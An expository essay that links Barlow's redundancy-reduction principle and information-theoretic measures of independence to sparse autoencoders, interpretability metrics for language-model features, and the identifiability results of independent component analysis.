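# Barlow's Redundancy-Reduction Principle and the Interpretability of Learned Features

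## Redundancy, independence and interpretability defined

In 1961 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed the redundancy-reduction principle, the hypothesis that sensory systems recode their input to remove redundancy, ideally into statistically independent units. Engineers and computer scientists later took up related ideas. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count Barlow among the forerunners of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers now use to break the internal state of a language model into parts that a person can read.

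The principle raises two questions about artificial neural networks. The first is whether it predicts which features a trained network learns, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The second is whether decorrelated or independent units are easier for people to interpret, where a unit is one coordinate of a representation, such as a single neuron.

A principle could predict a network's features exactly and people might still be unable to interpret them, because a network may rely on concepts for which, as Barez and colleagues point out, humans have no natural description. Even with familiar concepts, codes with independent units can differ in how easy they are to read. Suppose that half of all texts are in French and that, regardless of language, half contain a number. One code has a unit for "French" and a unit for "contains a number". Another code keeps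 the "French" unit but replaces the second with a unit that is on when exactly one of the two properties holds. Both codes use two independent units and preserve all the information about the two properties, but most people would find the second code harder to read.

Readable units can also arise for reasons unrelated to redundancy. If engineers train a network on photographs labelled by dog breed, its output unit for "beagle" is readable because people chose the label. That unit is not independent of the "poodle" unit, since a photograph of one dog rarely has both labels.

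### Redundancy, covariance and independence

Information theory measures the uncertainty of a unit by its entropy, H(u) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the values the unit can take and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A unit with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits, and it reaches that maximum only if it takes all its values equally often. The capacity of a code is the sum of these maxima over its units. Its redundancy is the capacity minus the joint entropy H(u₁, …, uₙ), which is the information that the units carry together. The gap has two parts:

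redundancy = [capacity − Σ H(uᵢ)] + [Σ H(uᵢ) − H(u₁, …, uₙ)]

The first bracket comes from units using their states unequally. For example, a binary unit that is on for one input in a hundred carries 0.08 bits out of a possible one. The second bracket is the total correlation, which comes from dependence between units and is zero only when they are independent. A code of rarely active units therefore has considerable redundancy in the broad sense even if its total correlation is zero. A factorial code is one that loses no information and has zero total correlation.

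Covariance is a cruder measure of dependence. For two units u and v it is E[uv] − E[u]E[v], where E is the average over inputs, and a set of units is decorrelated when this quantity is zero for every pair. Independence requires the joint distribution to equal the product of the separate ones, p(u, v) = p(u)p(v), so that knowing one unit gives no information about the other. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) show in *Independent Component Analysis* that if u and v are independent, then E[g(u)h(v)] = E[g(u)]E[h(v)] for any functions g and h. Zero covariance is the case where g(u) = u and h(v) = v. Independent units are therefore decorrelated, but decorrelated units can still depend on each other through squares, absolute values or other nonlinear functions.

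Covariance can be zero even when one variable completely determines another. For example, let x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let y be x squared. The covariance is zero because x and xy, which is x cubed, both average zero. The table gives the true probability of each combination of x and y, with the probability if they were independent in brackets.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
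| x = −1 | 0 (1/9) | 1/3 (2/9) |
| x = 0 | 1/3 (1/9) | 0 (2/9) |
| x = 1 | 0 (1/9) | 1/3 (2/9) |

The entropy of x is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The entropy of y, which is 0 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, is 0.918 bits. Because x determines y, the joint entropy is also 1.585 bits, and the total correlation is 1.585 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.918 bits, which is all of y's entropy. The pair has a capacity of log₂ 3 + 1 = 2.585 bits, so its redundancy is exactly one bit, with 0.918 from the dependence between x and y and 0.082 from the unequal use of y's two values.

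Hyvärinen and Oja give a more symmetrical example, a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Its covariance is zero too, but one variable is zero exactly when the other is not, and the two share one bit of information. A method that removes only covariance would remove nothing from either example.

With more than two units, checking pairs is not enough even to establish independence. Take the units "French", "contains a number" and "exactly one of the first two". Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third. The total correlation of the three units is therefore one bit.

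### Sparsity and orthogonality

A code is sparse if only a few of its units are active (nonzero) on any one input. Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, regardless of how often a network uses them together.

Independence, sparsity and orthogonality are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another. Zero total correlation is equivalent to independence, so it is not a separate property. Four examples are enough to rule out every implication between the three.

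- Two variables that are each spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which Hyvärinen and Oja use to illustrate independence, are almost never zero. They are independent and not sparse.
- In a code of a hundred units of which exactly one is on for each input, each equally often, the active unit reveals that the other ninety-nine are off. The code is very sparse, but its total correlation is about 1.4 bits.
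- The pixels of a photograph correspond to axes at right angles. Neighbouring pixels nonetheless tend to have similar brightness, and few are fully black. Orthogonal axes guarantee neither independence nor sparsity.
- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, each switched on independently with a probability of 0.00625, so that about 20 were active at a time. The activity is independent and sparse. The directions cannot all be orthogonal, because 100 dimensions have room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another.

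Data sets meant to imitate language models often mix these properties on purpose. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used artificial data with 16,384 features whose directions were random. About two thirds of the features belonged to family trees, in which a "child" could be active only if its "parent" was, and siblings could not be active together. Because the directions were random, the angle between two of them does not indicate whether their features occur together.

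### Activations, feature directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list is called the activation vector, or activation, and its length is the layer's dimension. In some parts of the network each number is the output of one neuron, and the simplest way to interpret the network would be to interpret its neurons one at a time. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one describable property and nothing unrelated.

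The alternative is to look for directions. On this view an activation x is approximately a sum,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the token in question. If one of the directions stands for Arabic script, its strength should be high on Arabic text and zero elsewhere. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are straight-line directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a network represents something by a curved shape or by several interacting subspaces.

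The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the features' directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so features interfere with one another, and that this arrangement benefits the network only if features are rarely active at the same time.

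Three features represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show why. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. If two features are active at that strength, each reads 0.5, weaker than it should be but still positive, while the third reads −1. If all three are active at that strength, the directions cancel, the activation is zero and the information is lost. Sparse features are seldom all active at once.

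Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found a related difficulty when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That constraint rules out superposition and makes the code as sparse as it can usefully be, yet some neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for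 both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions. This argument depends on the loss function that language models use, and it gives a reason not to equate sparsity with readability.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network in order to find such directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, the latents:

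f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents as x̂ = W_d f + b_d, and each column of the matrix W_d serves as the direction of one latent. In the basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out along with its later variants, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters.

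Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct than penalising their size, but the number does not change under small adjustments, so it provides no gradient for training. With a size penalty, an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by making every latent smaller and every decoder direction longer, so researchers usually fix the length of the directions at one. The penalty also reduces the strength of features that are plainly present, an effect called shrinkage.

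The top-k variant avoids both λ and shrinkage. It keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Batch top-k instead keeps an average of k latents per activation across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

Neither form of training includes a term for covariance or total correlation. An SAE is trained to have few active latents, and researchers have to measure whether those latents are also independent.

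A low loss also does not guarantee latents that people can interpret. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of unlimited width in which one latent is active at a time. It could assign a separate latent to every activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, while explaining nothing. Feature absorption is a fault that occurs in practice. On the token "short", a latent for "starts with S" and a latent for the word itself would both have to be active. If the word's latent absorbs part of the "starts with S" direction, it can represent both features alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" latent then stays inactive on "short", which leaves an unexplained gap in its coverage.

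### How researchers measure interpretability

Bricken and colleagues first hoped to judge their SAEs by an information measure similar to Barlow's principle, under which the best decomposition minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data. But this total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a small reconstruction error could have a lower total than a sparser one. They judged interpretability subjectively and used a model with only one layer, but the finding is a reason to measure interpretability separately from redundancy. Four kinds of interpretability measure are in common use.

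The oldest is a human label tested on new text. A researcher reads passages on which a latent is strongly active, writes a description, and then checks on other prompts whether the property is present when the latent is active (specificity) and whether the latent is active when the property is present (sensitivity). For a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues wrote a program that estimated how likely each token was to belong to that script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Sensitivity was lower. The latent was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another latent for Arabic was active instead.

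A label drawn from the strongest examples can miss what a latent does at weak activations, where the Arabic latent was least specific. The method also works better for some latents than others, because a program can easily check for particular characters but not for text about fantasy games. The researchers acknowledge that they picked their detailed cases for ease of analysis. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could also reflect patterns in the text that the network never uses. To rule that out, the researchers removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations and confirmed that the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

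Automated scores replace the human reader with a language model. Cunningham and colleagues use a model that reads samples of text on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. The model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other samples, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler form in which the model predicts only which passages will activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

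Such scores make it possible to assess thousands of latents, but a latent can score highly for being predictable even if it has no single meaning. The highest-scoring of five example latents listed by Cunningham and colleagues, at 0.57, was one that the model described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The procedure also ignores the latent's effect on the network's output, and the describing model can miss patterns that depend on the next or previous token.

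Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. Researchers take texts labeled for the concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and pick the k latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups. They then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means that one latent nearly suffices to detect the concept. The test covers only concepts that researchers have labeled. It also penalizes poor specificity only slightly. Chanin observes that a latent that is active more often than it should be loses little accuracy, because the classifier can set its own threshold.

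Targeted probe perturbation tests whether different concepts occupy different latents. Researchers train a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, and find the latents that matter most to each. They then set one class's latents to zero and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. If only that class's classifier loses accuracy, the SAE represents the concepts with separate latents.

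Latents can represent concepts separately without being statistically independent. In biographies where most of the nurses are women, accurate latents for "nurse" and "woman" will be correlated because the properties are. The perturbation test could give such a pair a perfect score, whereas a penalty on correlation would make the latents less accurate.

The last three measures belong to the SAEBench suite of Karvonen and colleagues, which has eight in all. The other five are:

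- loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation;
- feature absorption, which detects the gaps described above;
- unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject and spares others;
- spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting a few latents removes the unwanted one;
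- RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact and leave its neighbours alone, for instance by making a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language.

A high score on such tests does not prove that training has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their SAEs at or near random starting values, and these SAEs still had an automated score of 0.87 and a sparse probing score of 0.69, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

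Chanin audited six of the measures by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them through training and, where possible, comparing them with the ground truth in artificial data. Targeted probe perturbation did badly. Its scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions when ten latents were removed, and they fell during training when more were removed. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect decomposition below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of the original five, although it still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. Automated scores were fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check them against known features because the artificial data contained no language to describe.

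## Barlow's hypothesis of 1961 and his revision of 2001

### Shannon and Attneave

Barlow took the idea of redundancy from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow recalled Shannon's definitions as "a revelation", particularly as Shannon had applied them to written English. Readers can often guess the next letter in an English passage, so the letters carry far less information than random ones would. Barlow reasoned that signals from the sense organs are predictable too, and that a nervous system could exploit this.

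The American psychologist Fred Attneave published before Barlow. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) adapted a guessing game that Shannon had used on English. The picture showed a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall, divided into 4,000 cells. Players who could not see it went row by row, guessing each cell's colour until they were right. Random guessing would produce an average of one error per cell, or 4,000 in total. Six people made between 13 and 26 errors. Attneave estimated that the picture held 34 to 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5% redundant. The errors clustered where the colour changed, especially at corners. Few real scenes are this simple, and Attneave offered the game only as a demonstration.

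Attneave also argued that the brain could cope only with highly redundant input. The retina has at least four million cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight. If each cone is either firing or not, the retina has 2 to the power of four million possible states, far too many for each state to have its own neuron. He concluded that a major function of perception is to strip away some of the redundancy and describe the scene economically. He was willing for this description to lose detail. For example, a viewer will accept any similar texture in place of a sofa's random speckles. Barlow was more interested in codes that preserve all the information.

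### The 1961 hypothesis

In his 1961 chapter, *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow asked what sensory relays are for. A relay is a place where incoming nerve fibres pass their signals to other neurons, and Barlow included those at the highest levels of the brain. He considered three answers, any of which could be true together:

- Relays detect "passwords", meaning particular stimuli that call for a response. A small moving object makes a frog turn, hop and snap, and some cells in the frog's eye respond vigorously to that kind of object.
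- Relays are filters that other parts of the nervous system can adjust, so that what gets through depends on what the animal needs at the time.
- Relays recode messages so that redundancy falls and comparatively little information is lost.

Unlike a detector or a filter, a redundancy-reducing code does not have to discard most of its input. Barlow compared such a code to a morning paper that does not mention last night's sunset. Readers do not conclude that the sun stayed up, because they know that newspapers leave out routine events.

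To make the hypothesis precise, he assumed a noiseless pathway of F fibres, with R time intervals per second. In each interval a fibre either carries one impulse or carries none. If fibres fire in a fraction p of intervals on average, the pathway's capacity in bits per second is

C = −FR [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

and its redundancy is 1 − H/C, where H is the information that it actually carries per second. Barlow admitted that these assumptions were too simple and might be wide of the mark.

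In this scheme a relay can change only p. Fibres normally fire in fewer than half of the intervals, so the relay can lower the capacity C while keeping H the same by making them fire less often. The hypothesis thus becomes one of economy of impulses, in which the relay represents common inputs with few impulses and leaves outputs with many impulses for rare inputs. Fibres reach C only if they fire independently and equally often, so a code with no redundancy would have independent units.

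Barlow calculates capacity from the rate at which fibres actually fire. By this measure, a unit that is on for one input in a hundred has no redundancy, but it would have 0.92 bits of redundancy if its capacity were fixed at one bit. Barlow's later change of mind depends on this difference.

### A reversible code for two fibres

Barlow illustrated the hypothesis with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. In any interval there are four possible inputs (neither, A alone, B alone, or both) and four possible outputs. They can be matched one to one in 24 ways, all of them reversible, meaning that the input can always be recovered from the output. A simple "code finder" that Barlow and P. E. K. Donaldson had described in 1959 needed only the relative frequencies of the inputs to choose among them. The most common input gets no output impulses, and the rarest gets an impulse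 on both X and Y. That leaves two codes, which use the same number of impulses.

Barlow supposed that both inputs are infrequent and that B hardly ever occurs without A. The table shows one of the two most economical codes for this case, with made-up percentages that fit his description.

| Input | Share of intervals | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | Neither |
| A alone | 5% | X alone |
| A and B | 4% | Y alone |
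| B alone | 1% | X and Y |

The inputs average 0.14 impulses per interval, and the outputs 0.11. Redundancy by Barlow's measure falls from 17% to 1.5%, and the total correlation between the two fibres falls from 0.118 bits to 0.009.

Output Y copies B. Output X is active when exactly one of A and B is, and Barlow pointed out that no one could adequately describe such a fibre by its responses to either input alone. The recoding has made the units almost independent, but one of them is harder to describe than the input it replaced. Barlow expected this, and the chapter predicts that outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input. Its other two predictions are that responses to usual stimuli should weaken, and that a relay should change its code when the probabilities of the stimuli change.

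The search for the best code quickly becomes enormous as the number of fibres grows. Four on-off fibres allow about 21 trillion reversible codes. Barlow suggested that the nervous system could work in stages, without central control. It would first remove redundancy within small groups of neighbouring signals and then combine the results.

Barlow also saw recoding as a preparation for learning. An animal that receives a reward has to find which of a vast number of input patterns went with it. In an economical code, the number of impulses in a message is a rough guide to how rare the message is. A rat that runs a maze once a day could therefore limit its search to patterns that also occur about once a day. Recoding would make some other tasks harder. For example, the brain seems to need the average amount of light to control the size of the pupil, but the code tends to subtract averages.

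### From few impulses to selective cells

The 1961 hypothesis left open whether the output should have more or fewer fibres than the input. Barlow knew that the sensory areas of the cortex have vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and by his formula a larger pathway can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. In a speculation he called amusing, he took this to its limit and suggested that perhaps only one cell in a million is active at any instant. If the million cells together fired ten impulses a second, each would fire about once a day. He compared the cells to the vocabulary of a skilled writer, who can evoke a complex scene with four words a second from a stock of 10,000. If all choices were equally likely, the words would carry about 53 bits a second and the cells about 199.

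In 1972 Barlow made a more serious claim of this kind in *Single Units and Sensation*. The article opens with five "dogmas", which are reproduced in Information Philosopher's online profile *Horace Barlow*. One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Another is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which represents a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word stands for. Barlow later described these "cardinal cells" as less selective than a supposed "pontifical" neuron, which would represent a whole scene by itself, but more selective than the units of a typical distributed code, in which each unit helps represent many different things.

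This claim links the principle to interpretability. If each active cell represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word, a person might be able to describe what an animal perceives by describing what a few active cells represent.

Barlow had claimed that a description of single nerve cells and their influence on one another is complete enough for understanding how the nervous system functions. The vision scientist David Marr objected, in a passage Information Philosopher also quotes, that such a description leaves out the computational theory, which explains what the system computes and why. Even a full list of readable units would not provide that explanation.

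### The case for independent units

Economy of impulses favours codes with few active units. Barlow also wanted the units to be independent, because this makes it easy to notice when two events are connected.

Suppose one unit responds to the smell of smoke and another to the sound of a bell, and each is active in one minute out of 100. If they are independent, they should coincide in about one minute out of 10,000. If they coincide in 50 minutes out of 10,000, something probably links the smoke to the bell. An animal with independent units can work out the expected frequency of any combination by multiplying their individual frequencies. For 20 on-off units it needs to know 20 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 if the units could depend on one another in any way.

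Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that independent units let an animal form associations with logical functions of the units, such as "smoke but no bell", as well as with single units. He described knowledge of redundancy as a model of "what usually happens", against which the brain automatically compares each new message. Means, variances and covariances provide some of this knowledge. He suggested obtaining more through "minimum entropy coding", a search for the code that minimizes the sum of the units' individual entropies. In a reversible code the joint entropy is fixed, so lowering this sum also lowers the total correlation.

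A recurring coincidence is a sign that the units are no longer independent, so the code needs to change. In 2001, Barlow made the related point that what is redundant today was not necessarily redundant yesterday. An input becomes redundant for an animal only once the animal knows enough to predict it.

### Why Barlow gave up compression

In 2001, Barlow still thought that redundancy was important, but he had concluded that compression was the wrong use for it. He said his opinion had changed most on this point.

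Part of the evidence was anatomical. The two human optic nerves together have just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. This suggests that the cortex has more capacity than the optic nerves. Since it cannot create information that the eyes did not send, it must also be more redundant.

Barlow had at first hoped to avoid this conclusion by measuring capacity at the actual firing rate, as he had in 1961. That would work only if cortical neurons fired very rarely. If every optic nerve fibre carried its maximum of one bit per interval, each cortical neuron would have to fire in only about one interval in 7,000 for the formula to give the two pathways equal capacity. But estimates of cortical firing rates had risen once researchers recorded from unanaesthetised animals, and Barlow saw no convincing evidence of a large number of nearly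 silent neurons.

Compression seems more plausible in the eye, which has many more photoreceptors than the optic nerve has fibres, but Barlow had doubts even there. Photoreceptors are much slower than nerve fibres, and in moderate or bright light only a small proportion of them operate within their working range. The drop in capacity may therefore be proportionally smaller than the drop in number from photoreceptors to fibres.

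His other objection was that a compressed code would be bad for learning. A brain needs to estimate how often events occur, and compressed codes make counting unreliable because they typically keep many units active at once, with high and nearly equal frequencies. Suppose that two units are each active half of the time. They could always be active together, or never. Each unit's tally is the same in both cases, so the tallies do not show how often both units are active at once. A third unit that was active only when both were would count that event directly.

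If the two units were known to be independent, their separate counts would be enough, because the frequency of the combination would be the product of their frequencies. But to learn an association, an animal has to find combinations whose frequency differs from that product, so it must count the combinations themselves.

In *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001) calculated how much counting accuracy is lost when events share units. The occurrence of one event then interferes with the count of another. An animal can correct for the average interference, but the variance of its estimates still rises, so it needs more data to learn reliably. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow defined efficiency as the lowest possible variance divided by the actual variance, so an efficiency of 50% means twice the minimum variance.

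They studied two model neural networks. In one, learning changes connections according to the activity of the sending cell alone. At 50% efficiency, this network can count fewer events at once than it has cells. In the other, learning depends on the activity of both the sending and receiving cells, and the limit at the same efficiency is between a tenth and a quarter of the number of connections. Both limits are far below the number of events the same cells could represent without ambiguity.

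According to Barlow, in the simpler model, identifying which of R different input states is present takes log₂ R on-off units, but counting all the states reliably takes about R units. With 1,024 states, that is 10 units for identifying and about 1,000 for counting. The more complex model needs fewer units than the simpler one, but still many more than log₂ R.

The argument does not imply that every event should have its own unit. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow point out that distributed codes can detect and count many rare or unforeseen events. Overlap between two inputs does no harm if an animal doesn't need to tell them apart, and it can help the animal apply what it has learned about one to the other. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000), in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, add that almost all representations are partly distributed and partly localist,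 where "localist" means particular units stand for particular things. They argue that brains benefit from localist representation of the events that matter most to behaviour, partly because it makes detection efficient when the data are noisy.

A unit that is active for only one event is monosemantic, at least if a person can describe the event. The counting argument is therefore a reason, separate from saving capacity, to expect readable units. It is less clear whether the argument applies to artificial networks, because training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce a single measure of error, and the network may never need a separate count of each event.

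### Hidden and manifest redundancy

In 2001, Barlow proposed that sensory coding should convert redundancy from a hidden form into a manifest one, rather than reduce it. Manifest redundancy comes from unequal use of the units and is easy to discover. Hidden redundancy, or total correlation, comes from dependence between the units, and an animal that ignores it can make disastrous errors in estimating probabilities.

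The two-fibre code illustrates the conversion. The table gives its redundancy in bits per interval, with the capacity of each fibre now fixed at one bit.

| | Manifest | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs A and B | 1.277 | 0.118 | 1.395 |
| Outputs X and Y | 1.386 | 0.009 | 1.395 |

The total redundancy stays the same because the two fibres carry the same information before and after recoding. The code has made nearly all of the hidden redundancy manifest. Barlow came to think that this described economy of impulses better than "redundancy reduction", his 1961 name for it.

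If all the redundancy were manifest, the units would be independent and the code would be factorial. Barlow thought this would be exceedingly difficult with the number of units in a sensory system. It might be possible only in a hierarchy of stages, which could explain why the brain needs so many more neurons at higher levels. In his conclusions he asked only that statistical dependences "should either be absent, or easily obtained".

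Barlow still favoured having few active units. When a unit that is on for one input in a hundred becomes active, it conveys 6.6 bits, enough to contribute to a decision on its own. He gave the example of an animal in a hurry at a fork in the road, where it needs simple signs to food or safety rather than all the detailed evidence behind them. Impulses also use energy, and Barlow noted that this would be a reason to economise on them even if sparse activity did nothing to make redundancy manifest.

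Independence was harder to defend, because the counting argument favours units that overlap as little as possible. Two independent units that are each active for 10% of inputs overlap on 1% of inputs. If they are never active together, each event is easier to count, but the units are then negatively correlated, which adds 0.016 bits of hidden redundancy. Barlow concluded that Shannon's redundancy, which is based on entropy, might not be the right measure for the brain, and that the brain may need a code that reduces overlap.

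### Three predictions

Barlow's writings support three different predictions about a system that learns from redundant input.

- Fewer units: later stages should represent the input with fewer units than earlier ones. This follows if the purpose of recoding is to save channel capacity. The 1961 chapter did not require it, and by 2001 Barlow called economy in the number of neurons "a bad idea".
- Independent units: later stages should have a lower total correlation. Zero covariance would be weaker evidence. Barlow continued to regard a factorial code as an ideal, with the reservation about negative correlations.
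- Few active units: each input should activate only a small proportion of the units, however many there are. Barlow held to this from 1961 to 2001, although his reasons changed.

A system can satisfy one of these predictions and fail the others. Sparse autoencoders agree with the last and conflict with the first, because they use few latents at a time but have more latents than their input has dimensions. Researchers choose the number of latents and train for sparsity, so neither fact is evidence about what networks learn without these constraints.

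## When statistical independence can identify features: the mathematical results

Most data have many factorial codes, so Barlow's ideal of a factorial code does not by itself determine which features a system will represent. Mathematicians treat this as a question of identifiability. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) calls a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. For a code, the question is whether the true sources are the only independent units that fit the data.

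### Sixteen items and four bits

Suppose that 16 objects are equally common and that each is large or small, red or blue, round or square, and striped or plain. A code gives each object its own string of four bits. There are 16! such codes, or about 21 trillion, the same number as for Barlow's four fibres. The bits are independent in every one of these codes because all 16 strings are equally common. Each bit is on half of the time, and knowing the other three gives no information about it.

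Only 384 of the codes, about one in 54 billion, have one bit for each property. There are 24 ways to order the properties and 16 ways to choose which value of each counts as "on". There are 12,870 ways to choose the eight objects that turn a bit on, and only eight of these correspond to a property. Since each code has four bits, about one code in 400 has at least one bit that corresponds to a property.

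The difficulty comes from the equal frequencies. In the earlier example, half of the texts were in French and half contained a number, so "French" and "exactly one of the two" were independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of texts are in French and, regardless of language, three tenths contain a number. Then 34% of texts have exactly one of the properties. If "exactly one of the two" were independent of "French", both units would be on for 3.4% of texts, but they are both on for 7%. Only eight of the 24 possible two-bit codes now have independent units, and in all eight each unit stands for one property, so independence is enough to pick out the readable code in this case.

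### What whitening leaves undetermined

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, x = As, where A is an unknown mixing matrix. For example, if two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. ICA cannot recover the size, sign or order of the sources, because a change in A can cancel any change in these. Researchers therefore fix the scale by giving each source a variance of one.

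The first step is to centre the data by subtracting the mean. The second is to whiten them by multiplying by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix C:

z = C^(−1/2) x = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

The columns of E are the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds, and D holds the variances along them. Whitening therefore rotates the data onto the principal directions, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and rotates the result back.

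The covariance matrix of whitened data z is the identity matrix I. If R is any rotation, the covariance matrix of Rz is R I Rᵀ, which is also I. Every rotation of z is therefore decorrelated, and covariance cannot be used to choose among them.

Hyvärinen and Oja use an example with two evenly spread sources and the mixtures x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. The mixtures have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. Whitening turns them into

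z₁ = (s₁ + 5s₂)/√26 and z₂ = (5s₁ − s₂)/√26

The whitened signals are uncorrelated, but each still contains both sources. On a graph, the whitened points fill a square tilted by about 11 degrees, and only the tilt remains to be found. With n dimensions, the mixing matrix has n² entries, and whitening leaves n(n − 1)/2 angles unknown. For 100 dimensions, that is 4,950 unknowns instead of 10,000, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem.

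PCA chooses the rotation by ranking directions according to variance, but the sources need not lie along those directions. In the example, the two sources' directions are 27 degrees apart, while PCA always returns directions at right angles. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, wrote that PCA can impose independence only "up to the second order", and defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that minimises the dependence between components.

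### How non-Gaussian sources fix the rotation

A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source. A common measure is excess kurtosis,

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

for a variable y with a mean of zero. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat ones. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴.

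Suppose two independent sources each have unit variance and an excess kurtosis of 3, the value for the heavy-tailed Laplace distribution. Projecting them onto a direction at angle t from the first source gives y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t, which has an excess kurtosis of 3(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

| Angle from first source | Variance | Covariance with the perpendicular direction | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
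| 0° | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 15° | 1 | 0 | 2.63 |
| 30° | 1 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 60° | 1 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

Variance and covariance are the same at every angle, but kurtosis peaks at the angles of the two sources. For flat distributions, kurtosis is most negative at those angles, so ICA methods often maximise its absolute value.

Rotation can remove dependence that remains after decorrelation. For example, two variables that take the joint values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often have zero covariance but share one bit of mutual information. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces two independent variables, each positive or negative with equal probability. With variances scaled to one, each variable's excess kurtosis changes from −1 to −2, and the total correlation falls from one bit to zero.

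Entropy provides a more general version of the argument. Rotating the data does not change their joint entropy, so ICA can apply Barlow's minimum entropy coding by looking for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the components' individual entropies. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all variables with a given variance, so minimizing this sum means finding components that are less Gaussian overall.

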